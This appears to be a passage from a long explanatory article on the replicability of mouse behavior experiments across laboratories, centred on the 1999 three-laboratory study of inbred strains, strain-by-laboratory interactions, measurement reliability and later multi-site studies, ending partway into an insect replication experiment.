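# Why identical mice behave differently in different laboratories, and the standardization fallacy

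## Mouse strains, behavior tests and what a repeated result means

Laboratory mice of one inbred strain share almost all their genes, and researchers have long used them to study how genes affect behavior. In 1999 three laboratories, in Albany, Edmonton and Portland, tested the same strains with the same apparatus and protocol, but for several behaviors the differences between strains varied by laboratory. The following year Hanno Würbel, who studies animal behavior and welfare, argued that standardizing test conditions more strictly could not solve this problem, because it ties a result to one set of conditions. He called the belief that it could the standardization fallacy. Researchers have since tried varying conditions on purpose, spreading experiments over several laboratories, and widening the error margin around a single laboratory's result. A similar problem affects language models,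 whose scores on personality-like tests can shift with the wording of the prompt.

### Inbred strains and knockouts

An inbred strain is a line of mice mated brother to sister until its members are almost genetically identical. A mouse inherits one copy of each gene from each parent, and the two copies match at more places with each generation of inbreeding. The international naming rules require at least 20 consecutive generations of brother-sister mating, and all the animals must trace back to a single ancestral pair at the twentieth generation or later. According to *Genetic quality assurance and genetic monitoring of laboratory mice and rats*, a report by a working group of the Federation of European Laboratory Animal Science Associations, the two copies differ at no more than about 2 percent of places after 20 generations, and it takes an estimated 24 generations to get below 1 percent.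 Mice this similar permanently accept tissue transplants from others of their strain and sex. Chance determines which gene versions a strain ends up with, so a breeder who started again from the same founders would get a different strain.

C. C. Little began the first inbred strain, DBA, in 1909 to study inherited susceptibility to cancer. *Genetic quality*, an article on how breeding affects experiments, reports that scientists have described over 450 strains since. A few of them, above all C57BL/6 and BALB/c, now serve as general-purpose laboratory mice.

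Mice of the same inbred strain are only almost identical, as the title *Inbred lab mice are not isogenic* states (isogenic means genetically identical). New mutations keep arising. In *Reproducibility and replicability of rodent phenotyping in preclinical studies*, Kafkafi, Agassi and colleagues (2018) mention one in a closely managed DBA strain that went unnoticed in commercial stock and affected how much methamphetamine the mice consumed.

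Researchers compare strains to find out whether genes influence a behavior. Two mice of the same strain and sex have nearly the same genes, so differences between them come mostly from their surroundings, their history, chance or the measurement. If two strains grow up and take a test under the same conditions, and their averages differ by more than this within-strain scatter can explain, genes are the likely reason. *Inbred Mice Again at Stake* recounts that Halsey Bagg ran several strains through multiple-choice mazes early in the twentieth century and found that learning varied strongly between strains and very little within each. The best-known example is alcohol preference: C57BL mice prefer an alcohol solution to tap water, DBA mice hardly touch it, and many other strains fall in between. In his lecture *Genes, Environments, and Mouse Behavior*, Crabbe (2004), one of the three researchers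 who ran the 1999 experiment, traces this finding through studies from 1959 onward. Human genetics has no equivalent to a strain, which can supply as many near-copies as an experiment needs, rather than just a pair of twins, and supply more to another laboratory ten years later.

A knockout is a mouse in which geneticists have disabled one chosen gene. Researchers compare knockouts with unaltered mice of the same strain, called the background strain, so that ideally the two groups differ only in that gene. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, a group of institutes around the world, aims to knock out most of the roughly 20,000 mouse genes one at a time, all in the same background strain.

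The effect of knocking out a gene depends on the mouse's background strain, sometimes drastically. The project page of the 1999 experiment, *Multi-Center Trial of a Standardized Battery of Tests of Mouse Behavior*, describes an extreme case in which mice with a disabled gene lived and behaved almost normally on one background but could not survive on another. Genes code for proteins, not behaviors. Each protein works inside a system that thousands of other genes help to build, and conditions outside the animal regulate many of those genes. So "the effect of this gene on anxiety" always means its effect in mice with particular other genes, living in particular surroundings.

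### The open field and the elevated mazes

The open field is a bare walled arena, typically 40 to 50 cm across, in which an experimenter leaves one mouse for five or ten minutes. Software or an observer records how far the mouse travels and how long it spends near the walls or in the center. Researchers take distance as a measure of general activity and time spent away from the center as a sign of anxiety, since mice avoid bright open spaces.

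The elevated plus maze is a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones. *The use of the elevated plus maze* (Walf and Frye, 2007) describes a protocol in which the experimenter places the animal at the junction, facing an open arm, and records for five minutes how often it enters each kind of arm and how long it stays there. A mouse that keeps to the walled arms is considered more anxious. The main evidence for this interpretation is that drugs that relieve anxiety in people tend to bring animals out onto the open arms. The elevated zero maze uses the same idea but is a ring, with two opposite quarters walled and two open, so it has no central square where a mouse is in neither kind of arm.

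Researchers infer anxiety from these scores, and the inference is sometimes weak. A mouse that explores little may be anxious, sedated or just slow. *Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety* (HARKing means fitting a hypothesis to results already in hand) starts from an earlier review of 2,476 outcomes from such tests. In that review, diazepam, an established anti-anxiety drug, had almost as many negative effects as positive ones on the number of floor squares that mice crossed in the open field, under comparable test conditions. Most of the argument over replicability concerns the scores, but two laboratories can agree on open-arm time and both be wrong about what it measures.

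### Why laboratories standardize

Tests that share a name often differ in practice. The plus maze stood 1 m above the ground in *14-3-3ζ deficient mice in the BALB/c background display behavioural and anatomical defects* and 37.5 cm above the floor in *Age-related neuroendocrine, cognitive, and behavioral co-morbidities are promoted by HIV-1 Tat expression*. In the zero maze, the first study started each mouse in an open quarter, while *Perinatal western‐type diet and associated gestational weight gain alter postpartum maternal mood* started it on the border between an open and a closed quarter. The published scores alone don't show how much of a disagreement between two such studies comes from the mice and how much from the test setup.

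Standardization means holding the animals, housing and test conditions of an experiment constant. Crabbe sorts the conditions into two groups. The test environment includes the apparatus, how the animals are handled, scored and moved from the home cage, and the people who do the work. The laboratory environment is everything the mice live with, such as air, humidity, tap water, noise, lighting, cages, bedding and food. A second laboratory can copy the bedding and food but not the air. Laboratories that adopt the same protocol or kind of equipment while other local conditions still differ are practicing harmonization, which is as close as separate laboratories can come to standardization.

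Apart from making results easier to compare, standardization saves animals, and the saving can be large. Suppose a researcher expects two strains to differ by 10 seconds in open-arm time, and wants the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level. The number of mice needed per strain is then roughly

16 × (standard deviation)² ÷ (expected difference)²

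where the standard deviation measures the scatter among mice of the same strain. With a standard deviation of 20 seconds the experiment needs about 64 mice per strain. If stricter control of age, cage and time of day brings the standard deviation down to 10 seconds, 16 mice will do. Half the scatter means a quarter of the animals, which matters to budgets and also to ethics committees, whose rules press researchers to use as few animals as the question allows.

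### What it means for a result to hold

Internal validity is the extent to which an observed difference comes only from what the experimenters varied. An experiment that tests all of strain A in the morning and all of strain B in the afternoon lacks internal validity, because the time of day could explain the result as well as the genes could. External validity is the extent to which a result holds under conditions or in populations other than those tested, such as in older mice, females, bigger cages or another city. An experiment can have high internal validity but low external validity.

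Replicability means obtaining a consistent result when someone repeats a study with new data. Researchers use the term inconsistently. Kafkafi and colleagues reserve "reproducibility" for getting the same figures and conclusions by reanalyzing the same data, but they note that other researchers swap the two terms. Many of the animal papers write "reproducibility" when they mean a new study with new mice. Concern about whether results can be repeated elsewhere goes back at least to the seventeenth century. Kafkafi and colleagues describe how Christiaan Huygens, who had observed an odd effect involving a vacuum in Amsterdam, was asked to produce it in Robert Boyle's laboratory in London to show that it did not occur only in his own room with his own equipment.

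To judge whether a strain difference has repeated in a second laboratory, one has to compare its size in the two laboratories directly. A common test is whether the second study also reached statistical significance, but this often fails even when nothing about the mice has changed. Suppose a strain difference is real and the same size everywhere, and two laboratories each have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Both will detect it 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and 32 percent of the time only one will. A reader who knows only that the result was significant in Portland and not in Albany cannot tell whether the mismatch is due to chance or the strain difference really varies between laboratories.

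### Laboratory effects and interactions

The invented figures below show the average number of seconds that two strains spend on the open arms. Laboratory 1 has the same scores throughout, and Laboratory 2 has three alternative sets of scores.

| | Strain A | Strain B | A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Laboratory 2, both strains shift alike | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Laboratory 2, difference shrinks | 65 | 60 | 5 |
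| Laboratory 2, difference reverses | 50 | 70 | −20 |

If both strains shift by the same amount, every mouse in Laboratory 2 spends about 20 seconds longer in the open, perhaps because the room is dimmer. An equal shift in all strains' scores between laboratories is called a laboratory effect. Strain A still spends 20 seconds longer in the open than strain B, so researchers in either laboratory would reach the same conclusion about the strains' genes.

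In the last two rows the difference itself changes. This is a strain-by-laboratory interaction, and one gets its size by subtracting one laboratory's strain difference from the other's: 20 − 5 = 15 seconds where the difference shrinks, 20 − (−20) = 40 where it reverses, and 20 − 20 = 0 for the pure laboratory effect. Statisticians write each score as a sum:

score = overall average + strain + laboratory + (strain × laboratory) + individual scatter

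When a researcher subtracts strain B from strain A inside one laboratory, the laboratory term drops out because both strains carry it. The interaction term remains, so only an interaction threatens a claim about genes. In the last row, Laboratory 1 would publish that strain A is the less anxious strain and Laboratory 2 would publish the opposite, and both experiments could be internally valid. Testing a thousand more mice in Laboratory 1 would make its 20-second estimate more precise but wouldn't change the result in Laboratory 2. Kafkafi and colleagues report such reversals in most of the multi-laboratory datasets they cite, with significant differences in opposite directions at different sites.

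A laboratory effect is harmless only if each laboratory tests both strains. Suppose a team in Laboratory 2 tests only strain B and compares it with a published figure for strain A from Laboratory 1. If the laboratory effect shifts both strains equally, the team would compare 60 seconds with 60 seconds and miss the real difference of 20 seconds.

The shrinking difference could reflect chance or the choice of scale. With 16 mice per strain in each laboratory and a standard deviation of 10 seconds, the standard error of the interaction (its typical chance error) is 5 seconds, so an interaction of 15 seconds is hard to attribute to chance. With a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the standard error is 10 seconds, and chance could easily explain the same interaction. The scale matters because strains can show an interaction when compared in seconds but none when compared by ratio. If conditions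 in Laboratory 2 doubled every score, the strains would average 120 and 80 seconds, and the difference would grow from 20 seconds to 40 while the ratio stayed at 1.5. Rescaling cannot remove a reversal, though, as long as it keeps these averages in order.

### One genotype, several behaviors

An animal's genotype is its genetic makeup, and its phenotype is its observable traits, including behavior. Phenotypic plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to develop and behave differently in different environments. A researcher could in principle plot a strain's behavior against some feature of the environment, such as cage size. Geneticists call the resulting line the strain's norm of reaction. If two strains have sloping but parallel lines, moving both to a new environment shifts their behavior equally, which is the laboratory effect in the table. If the lines converge or cross, the difference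 between the strains depends on the environment, which is called a gene-by-environment interaction. A strain-by-laboratory interaction is a gene-by-environment interaction in which the environment is a whole laboratory and nobody knows which feature of it matters.

The environment can also change the effect of knocking out a gene. Mice that lack a certain receptor in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, have memory deficits that enriched surroundings can overcome. A laboratory with enriched cages and one with bare cages could therefore disagree about whether the missing receptor impairs memory, even if neither made a mistake. Some behaviors change little across environments, and the taste of C57BL mice for alcohol seems to be one of them. A single laboratory can't tell from its own data how much a strain's behavior depends on the environment, because it has tested each strain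 in only one.

Plasticity also works over a lifetime. Before its first maze test, a mouse has spent weeks with a particular mother, cage, water supply and set of handlers. Even if a second laboratory copies the maze exactly, its mice grew up in a different environment.

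## The 1999 experiment in Albany, Edmonton and Portland

Before this experiment, laboratories had sometimes got different results from the same strain, and it was hard to tell why. For example, John Crabbe's laboratory in Portland had reported that low doses of alcohol made C57BL/6 mice slightly more active, while Bruce Dudek's laboratory in Albany found no effect. Such a disagreement could come from differences in the test or in the mice's surroundings. In *Genetics of Mouse Behavior*, Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999) tried to rule out the first explanation by giving the same tests to the same strains at the same time in Albany, Edmonton and Portland. If the strain differences still varied from city to city, the cause had to be chance or something about the laboratories.

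Whether different laboratories would get the same results mattered most for knockout mice. Several laboratories will eventually test a common inbred strain, and repeated experiments usually settle their disagreements. But knockouts are often scarce, and the only description of their behavior tends to come from a single laboratory using a limited set of tests.

### The mice and the schedule

The team tested eight kinds of mice. Six were inbred strains: A/J, BALB/cByJ, C57BL/6J, DBA/2J and two closely related strains called 129/Sv-ter and 129/SvEvTac. The seventh, B6D2F2, was the second generation of a cross between C57BL/6J and DBA/2J. Unlike inbred mice, B6D2F2 mice differ genetically from one another, because each inherits its own mixture of the two strains' genes. The eighth was a knockout on the 129/Sv-ter background that lacked the 5-HT1B receptor, one of the receptors through which serotonin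 acts on nerve cells. The team treated all eight as strains in its analysis.

Each laboratory planned to test 128 mice, four for each combination of strain, sex and origin (shipped or locally bred). That gave 16 mice per strain in each laboratory, enough for a 90 percent chance of detecting a modest strain-by-laboratory interaction at the 1 percent significance level. Crabbe said in his later lecture that 379 mice were tested, five fewer than the planned 384.

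The team compared shipped mice with locally born ones because researchers often complained that mice from a supplier behaved differently from mice of the same strain reared in-house. Those researchers blamed the stress of shipping, but the team could find no data either way. Breeding stock traveled to all three laboratories on 2 or 3 December 1997, and each laboratory set up its mating pairs on 13 January 1998. In mid-March a second batch of mice, matched in age to the locally born ones, arrived from outside and had five weeks to settle in.

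Testing began in all three laboratories on 20 April 1998, between 8:30 and 9:00 by the local clock, when the mice were 77 days old. Half of the mice started that day and half a week later. Every mouse took the tests in the same order:

- **Day 1, open field.** The mouse spent 15 minutes in an arena 40 cm square, inside a dark, sound-attenuated chamber, while an automatic monitor recorded its movements.
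- **Day 2, elevated plus maze.** The mouse explored the maze for five minutes in front of a video camera.
- **Day 3, rotarod.** The mouse had to keep its balance on a rotating rod that accelerated from 0 to 100 revolutions per minute in 75 seconds. It had ten attempts.
- **Day 4, water escape.** The mouse swam to a visible platform eight times in close succession.
- **Day 5, cocaine.** The mouse returned to the open field straight after an injection of 20 mg of cocaine per kilogram of body weight. Its score was the distance it traveled minus its distance on Day 1.
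- **After a weekend off, alcohol preference.** The mouse lived alone with only tap water for two days, then chose for four days between tap water and a 6 percent alcohol solution.

### What the team matched and what it could not

The three researchers exchanged several hundred emails to agree on common conditions. Wahlsten built the plus mazes and water mazes in Edmonton and shipped copies to the other two laboratories, and a manufacturer lent him open-field monitors that matched the ones they used. All three laboratories used the same brand of food and bedding, kept four or five mice to a cage, changed the cages on the same days, weaned the pups at 21 days, and handled the mice with gloves rather than forceps. They also marked the animals by the same method and at the same time. Two of the researchers normally tested mice during the light part of the animals' daily cycle and the third during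 the dark part, so the third switched to the light part.

The team put uniformity ahead of its own preferences elsewhere too. The University at Albany's *Goals of the Study*, a slide from the project's website, says the shared procedure may sometimes not have been the best one for the task. Experimenters identified mice by cage number to limit the influence of their expectations, although they could recognize some strains by coat color. They tested the mice in a randomized order, and the University at Albany's *Protocol Implementation* says this order differed between laboratories.

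Some conditions still differed between the laboratories. Each had its own experimenters, tap water, air handling, humidity and room layout, and they bought cocaine and alcohol from different batches. Only Portland required filters over the cage tops. The experimenter in Edmonton, who was highly allergic to mice, was the only one to wear a respirator, and wore it throughout the testing. Because these conditions varied together, the design could not separate the effect of the respirator from the effects of Edmonton's water or air. Later experiments had to look for the conditions that mattered.

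The team could rule out a few explanations, including a difference in the cocaine's potency. Edmonton's cocaine came from a different source than the other two laboratories', and a more potent batch might have made Edmonton mice react more strongly. But the unusually strong response occurred only in the three kinds of mice with 129 ancestry, and a stronger drug should have affected the other five as well.

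### How the authors measured each influence

Crabbe and his co-authors needed to compare the influence of strain, laboratory and their interaction on scores as unlike as seconds, centimeters and grams. They used partial omega squared, which is the share of the variance in the scores that a factor would account for if it were the only factor in the experiment:

partial ω² = variance due to the factor ÷ (variance due to the factor + individual scatter)

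Individual scatter is the variance among mice of the same strain, sex and origin in the same laboratory. The calculation also subtracts the variance expected from chance alone. A value of 0 means the factor has no influence, and 0.5 means it contributes as much variance as individual scatter.

The values for different factors cannot be added to get the total share of variance explained, because each has its own denominator. For the number of arm entries on the plus maze, the values for strain, laboratory and interaction sum to 0.92, but all the factors together accounted for only 66 percent of the variance.

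Crabbe and colleagues reported these effect sizes:

| Measure | Strain | Laboratory | Strain × laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open field, distance | 0.600 | 0.157 | 0.059 |
| Open field, vertical movements | 0.788 | 0.281 | – |
| Cocaine, change in distance | 0.338 | 0.053 | 0.086 |
| Plus maze, total arm entries | 0.385 | 0.327 | 0.210 |
| Plus maze, time in open arms | 0.082 | 0.212 | 0.066 |
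| Water escape, time to platform | 0.221 | – | – |
| Alcohol consumed per kg of body weight | 0.483 | – | – |
| Body weight | 0.408 | 0.204 | 0.071 |

A dash means that the effect was not significant at the 0.01 level, not that it was zero. With about 380 mice, eight strains and three laboratories, an estimated interaction must reach roughly 0.04 to be significant at that level, so a dash in the last column could represent an interaction not much smaller than the one for open-field distance. The table has a dash for the effect of laboratory on alcohol drinking, but one of the project's own slides, the University at Albany's *General Conclusions From Present State of Data Analysis*, lists a laboratory effect on alcohol consumption, perhaps under a looser threshold. The same slide describes the strain pattern in water escape as only partly consistent across laboratories, where the table also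 has dashes.

The water-escape row also includes only seven of the eight strains. Most A/J mice stayed close to the wall of the pool and never reached the platform, so they had no escape time to analyze.

### What repeated

Several familiar strain differences appeared in all three cities, although people sometimes cite this experiment as proof that nothing in mouse behavior replicates. Strain had a significant effect on every behavior in the table. A/J mice moved little in all three laboratories, and C57BL/6J mice moved a great deal. The long-known difference in alcohol drinking between C57BL/6J and DBA/2J mice also reappeared, and the amounts they drank were closely comparable across the laboratories.

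Strains that were more active on one apparatus also tended to be more active on another. The researchers averaged each strain's scores over the three laboratories and compared its activity in the first five minutes of the open field with its total arm entries on the plus maze. The correlation was 0.91, where the maximum is 1. In a commentary on this experiment and a later one, MacKay and Anholt (2007) called the strong effects of genotype reassuring, but they also described gene-by-environment interaction as pervasive.

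The team picked strains that earlier work had shown to differ markedly on these tasks, so the effect sizes in the first column are probably larger than a random selection of strains would give.

Shipping made almost no difference, even though some mice had a short truck ride from Germantown, New York, to Albany and others spent two days in transit to Edmonton in winter. Only one measure in the table, water escape, showed a significant effect of origin, and that effect was small (0.026). The strains did not differ significantly in how they reacted to shipping. The finding applies to mice that have had five weeks to recover, so a laboratory that tests its mice a few days after delivery can't rely on it.

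### What changed from one laboratory to another

The laboratories differed on nearly every measure. Edmonton mice were on average more active in the open field than mice in Albany or Portland. Edmonton mice of all strains also spent more time on the open arms of the plus maze, which researchers usually interpret as a sign of lower anxiety. Laboratory had a larger effect on open-arm time (0.212) than strain did (0.082).

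The interactions between strain and laboratory were a bigger problem, because they changed the differences between strains. 129/SvEvTac mice were much less active in Albany than in the other two laboratories. In Portland, B6D2F2 mice reacted very strongly to cocaine and A/J mice hardly reacted, but this contrast was missing in Albany and Edmonton. Portland mice also spent less time on the open arms, and the difference was especially large in three of the eight strains.

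Partial omega squared makes it hard to see how much such changes matter, but one can convert it into differences between strains. Dividing a value by one minus itself gives the factor's variance as a multiple of the individual scatter. For eight strains, the typical difference between two of them, in standard deviations of that scatter, is then

√(2 × 8/7 × partial ω² ÷ (1 − partial ω²))

Applied to the interaction, the same formula gives the typical amount by which a strain difference in one laboratory departs from its average over all three. ("Typical" means the root mean square over all pairs of strains.)

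| Measure | Typical strain difference | Typical departure in one laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open field, distance | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Plus maze, total arm entries | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Plus maze, time in open arms | 0.45 | 0.40 |

In the open field, two strains typically differ by 1.9 standard deviations, and a departure of 0.4 will rarely change which one looks more active. For open-arm time, the departure is nearly as large as the difference between strains, so a single laboratory could easily find no difference between two strains that differ on average, or find a difference in the wrong direction.

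Of the behaviors tested, alcohol drinking gave the most consistent results across the three laboratories. Crabbe and his co-authors point out that it was the only test that ran for days in the home cage, with hardly any handling. This may explain the consistency, but one test isn't enough to establish that, and the unusually large difference in drinking between C57BL and DBA mice may also have contributed.

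Body weight is a useful comparison because it doesn't depend on how a mouse reacts to a maze or a stranger. It too showed a significant interaction between strain and laboratory, at 0.071, slightly larger than the one for open-field distance. Evidently the laboratory affected growth more in some strains than in others. The variability of behavior is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem, and Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek suggest that other physical traits may be affected to a similar extent.

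### The 5-HT1B knockout

To find out what the missing serotonin receptor does, the team compared the knockouts with unaltered 129/Sv-ter mice. On the plus maze, the knockouts entered more arms than the controls in Portland, did not differ from them in Edmonton, and tended to enter fewer in Albany. In the open field, they traveled farther than the controls in Portland and, to a lesser extent, in Albany, but again did not differ from them in Edmonton.

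If each laboratory had worked alone, the three would probably have published different conclusions about the same gene. Portland would have reported that mice without the receptor are hyperactive, and Edmonton would have reported no effect on activity. Albany's results would have been hard to interpret, because its knockouts moved more than the controls on the first day but about the same or slightly less on the second.

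The evidence for these contrasts is weaker than the story suggests. Each comparison involves only 16 knockouts and 16 controls per laboratory. The plus-maze result has a P value of 0.02, which would have missed the paper's 0.01 threshold for analyses of variance, and the reversal in Albany was only a tendency. The open-field result is stronger, with a P value of 0.002. Geneticists worry about the knockout case, but the interactions across all eight strains are better evidence for the general point.

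In 1996 Crabbe and other researchers had reported that knockout mice without this receptor drank much more alcohol than 129/Sv-ter controls, and four replications had confirmed it. In 1998 none of the three laboratories detected the difference. So even for alcohol drinking, where the large strain differences were stable for decades, the effect of a single gene could fail to appear, and agreement among several laboratories at one time did not guarantee that a result would hold at another.

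### How much of the disagreement was noise

Strain differences can fail to repeat because a test measures them poorly. The experiment could check for this because each laboratory tested its mice in two groups of 64, a week apart. For each laboratory, the team averaged each strain's scores in the first group and correlated these eight averages with those from the second.

| Measure | Correlation between the two groups, at each of the three sites |
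| --- | --- |
| Open field, distance | 0.97, 0.74, 0.87 |
| Body weight | 0.83, 0.74, 0.90 |
| Plus maze, time in open arms | 0.32, 0.52, 0.26 |

Activity in the open field was about as repeatable as body weight, but time spent in the open arms of the maze was less repeatable, even when the same people used the same rooms and mazes only a week later. Strain averages that barely match from one week to the next in the same laboratory can't be expected to match those from another laboratory.

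Averages over both groups are more reliable than averages over one, and a standard formula, 2r ÷ (1 + r), converts the correlation r between the two halves into the reliability of the whole. For open-arm time it gives 0.48, 0.68 and 0.41 for the three laboratories. If two laboratories had exactly the same true strain differences, their observed averages would correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is 0.45 to 0.58 for open-arm time and 0.89 to 0.96 for open-field distance. A weak correlation between two laboratories' open-arm times is therefore poor evidence that the strains really behaved differently in the two places.

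These estimates are rough. A correlation of 0.32 from eight strains is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to above 0.8, and the team offers its figures only as lower bounds on reliability. The University at Albany's *Summary and Implications* lists both unreliable measurement and gene-by-environment interaction as reasons for unstable results, and recommends using more animals. The recording method may have contributed to the unreliability. The team filmed the plus maze but used automatic monitors for the open field, and the University at Albany's *Highlights of Lessons from the Multi-Center Standardization Trial* calls later scoring from videotape markedly inferior.

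Noise can't account for everything, however. The significance test for an interaction compares the unevenness between laboratories with the scatter among individual mice. Five of the eight measures in the table passed that test at the 0.01 level, whereas chance alone would produce about one pass in a hundred. The authors did not correct for the number of tests they ran, and the table shows only a selection of measures, without the rotarod, but neither fact could plausibly explain five passes out of eight. Noise probably explains much of the visible disagreement in open-arm time about which strain is more anxious, but it explains little of the disagreement in open-field distance, where the interaction was real but small.

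It is less clear whether the interactions reflect lasting features of the three laboratories. The authors found no strong sign that strain differences shifted between the two groups of mice within a laboratory, but those groups were only a week apart. A single run of the experiment can't distinguish something peculiar to Albany in the spring of 1998 from something permanent about Albany. The authors say it would be important to know whether each laboratory would get its own pattern again.

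### The authors' two readings

Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek offered an optimistic and a cautious interpretation of their results. In the optimistic one, genes mattered for every behavior, well-known strain differences reappeared, and very large differences are unlikely to depend much on the laboratory. They also wrote that genotype accounted for 30 to 80 percent of the total variability in every behavior they studied. In their table, five behavioral measures fall within that range, from 0.338 to 0.788, but the value for genotype is only 0.221 for water escape and 0.082 for open-arm time. Crabbe's lecture has a similar inconsistency. He first calls genotype the most important variable except for open-arm time, but later says it had the strongest effect on all behaviors.

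The results call for caution about smaller genetic effects, which include most effects of knocking out one gene. Suppose a knockout increases the number of arm entries by half a standard deviation on average. If its effect varied between laboratories as much as the strain differences did, by about 0.8 standard deviations, one laboratory could find a large increase and another a decrease. The paper therefore warns against uncritically attributing a specific change in behavior to the deleted gene when only one laboratory has observed it.

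Both readings can be true, since they apply to effects of different sizes. The optimistic one applies to large effects, such as the preference of C57BL/6J mice for alcohol, which geneticists can usually establish without three laboratories. It offers them limited reassurance, because the effects they most want to discover are mostly small enough for the laboratory to change the result.

"Genetics of Mouse Behavior: Interactions with Laboratory Environment" recommends that researchers first replicate a small genetic effect in their own laboratory. Before concluding that a gene influences anxiety, for example, they should also, if possible, test the mice in several laboratories and with several tests of anxiety. Coordinating several laboratories is harder than running a study in one, but according to the project's slides it also has a practical advantage, because an accident in one laboratory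 doesn't ruin the whole study.

They were less sure that stricter standardization of the tests would markedly improve replicability, and their own experiment had already shared more conditions than most laboratories could hope to. They also feared that settling early on an "industry standard" could hide interesting interactions, when behavioral researchers disagree about the best way to run almost every test.

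## Later studies that shared one protocol across laboratories

The 1999 experiment couldn't show whether its shared protocol had helped, because no laboratory also tested the same strains with its usual methods. Several teams have since used shared protocols to test other strains, treatments and species in multiple laboratories. Most of their studies also lack this comparison, but they show how much results still differ between laboratories, and for which behaviors.

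### Strain differences over half a century

Wahlsten and Crabbe, two of the three researchers behind the 1999 experiment, later took part in a much broader comparison. *Stability of inbred mouse strain differences in behavior and brain size* (Wahlsten, Bachmanov and colleagues, 2006) compared recent results from several laboratories with one another and with experiments from 30 to 50 years earlier. Some of the recent data came from a survey of 21 inbred strains in Edmonton and Portland, now in a public database as Jackson Laboratory's *Wahlsten1* (2003).

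The team correlated the strains' scores in one study with their scores in another to see whether strain differences had lasted. For locomotor activity and alcohol preference, most of the correlations fell between 0.85 and 0.98, at least as high as those for brain weight. Mackay and Anholt put the average correlation at 0.89 for both behaviors. They put the interaction between genotype and environment at 17 percent of the main effects for activity and 18 percent for alcohol preference.

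Even with a correlation of 0.89, as they point out, particular pairs of strains can give different results in two laboratories. If strain averages follow a normal distribution, about 15 percent of randomly chosen pairs would reverse order between two laboratories, and most of those pairs would be close to begin with. Two strains that differ by a typical amount in the first laboratory would reverse order in the second only about 3 percent of the time, but strains a quarter as far apart would do so about 31 percent of the time.

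The elevated plus maze gave much less stable results. Strain averages often differed greatly between laboratories, and sometimes changed when the same laboratory moved to another site within its university. Some of this variation must be measurement error, since in the 1999 experiment the time mice spent in the open arms was barely consistent from one week to the next, even in the same rooms.

Mouse strains differed in activity and alcohol preference in much the same way in the 1950s as in the 2000s, even though the earlier and later laboratories had not agreed on a protocol. More recent studies also did not correlate better with one another than older ones. The stability of these strain differences therefore depends little on shared protocols. It also doesn't come from a few dependable strains, because Wahlsten and colleagues found no strain that was unusually stable or unstable across a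 wide range of behaviors.

The differences between ordinary mouse laboratories may also be fairly small compared with what an animal could encounter. Mackay and Anholt contrast the mouse results with experiments in which researchers deliberately reared fruit flies at different temperatures and culture conditions. In those experiments, the effects of between 47 and 68 percent of the gene regions that influence the number of sensory bristles depended on the conditions. The interactions of 17 and 18 percent were measured in mouse laboratories that were already much alike.

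### A test battery in five European centers

Programs that disable genes one after another need many laboratories to test the resulting mice, and the laboratories' results have to be comparable. EUMORPHIA, a European research program, wrote a standard step-by-step procedure for each test for this purpose. *Reliability, robustness, and reproducibility in mouse behavioral phenotyping* (Mandillo, Tucci and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial of these procedures at five centers in France, Germany, Italy and the UK.

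The centers tested four inbred strains often used as background strains: C57BL/6J, C3HeB/FeJ, BALB/cByJ and 129S2/SvPas. The battery included the open field, the rotarod, a grip-strength test, a Y-shaped maze for working memory and a tail-flick test of pain sensitivity. It also included SHIRPA, a quick examination of neurological function, and a test of prepulse inhibition, which is how much a faint sound reduces a mouse's startle at a loud one that follows.

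The procedures gave reproducible results for "a number of" the scores, but the team identified several uncontrolled variables that confounded the comparison. The results support harmonization only modestly, because a battery of seven tests yields many scores, and some would probably agree across centers under any reasonable protocol. The four strains were also an easier test than the single-gene mutants the program was preparing for.

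*Reproducibility via coordinated standardization* is a better guide to single genes. Three research centers harmonized their apparatus, protocol and some environmental conditions, then tested rats that lacked *Shank2*, a gene that matters for the connections between nerve cells. At all three centers, the knockouts were more active and behaved more repetitively than their unaltered littermates. A drug that blocks one type of glutamate receptor reduced both abnormalities, more so at higher doses. The effect of one missing gene can therefore repeat across laboratories, even though the three laboratories of 1999 got different results for the 5-HT1B receptor. But the study had no control arm with local protocols, so it is unclear whether harmonization made the results consistent.

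### Shared protocols against local ones

Arroyo-Araujo, Voelkl and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic assessment of the replicability and generalizability of preclinical findings*, examined drug effects in mice both when each laboratory used its own protocol and when all used the same one. The other studies lacked this comparison. Hanno Würbel, who had coined the term "standardization fallacy", was a coauthor. According to Mundinger, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior*, harmonization substantially reduced the variation between laboratories in the 2022 study.

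Statisticians write the between-laboratory variance of an effect as τ² (tau squared). It measures how much the true effect differs from laboratory to laboratory, after subtracting the scatter that small samples produce by chance. One can divide it roughly into two parts:

τ² = variance from differences in protocol + variance from everything else

Harmonization can remove differences in method between laboratories, but not differences such as the air, the building, the staff and the animals' earlier experiences. The result from Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues means that differences in method accounted for a substantial part of the variation between laboratories in the drug effects they studied. If the same holds elsewhere, some of the disagreement in the published literature comes from differences that laboratories could remove by agreeing on a method.

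How much a common protocol reduces differences between sites may vary by field. Mundinger and colleagues mention an analysis of coordinated ecological experiments at many sites, which found that more uniform methods did not consistently make the effects more uniform. They suggest that the sites differed so much biologically that the methods hardly mattered. Mouse laboratories that buy the same strain from the same breeder probably have more to gain from a common protocol than field stations with different soils and species.

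Agreement under one shared protocol still leaves open whether another would have given all the laboratories a different answer.

### Three insect experiments in three laboratories

Mundinger and colleagues asked whether insect experiments have the same problem. Laboratories in Münster, Bielefeld and Jena each contributed one experiment that had previously given a significant result, and each laboratory then ran all three experiments from written protocols. They matched temperature, humidity and light as closely as they could, but bought or collected most of the insects' food locally.

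The first experiment used larvae of the turnip sawfly. In each laboratory, 30 larvae went without food for three hours while 30 others were given cabbage. An experimenter then picked up each larva with forceps, dropped it 5 cm into a dish, and timed how long it stayed curled up and motionless, a response that may be a defense against predators. An hour later, a camera recorded how far it crawled in ten minutes. The researchers expected the hungry larvae to start moving sooner and crawl farther.

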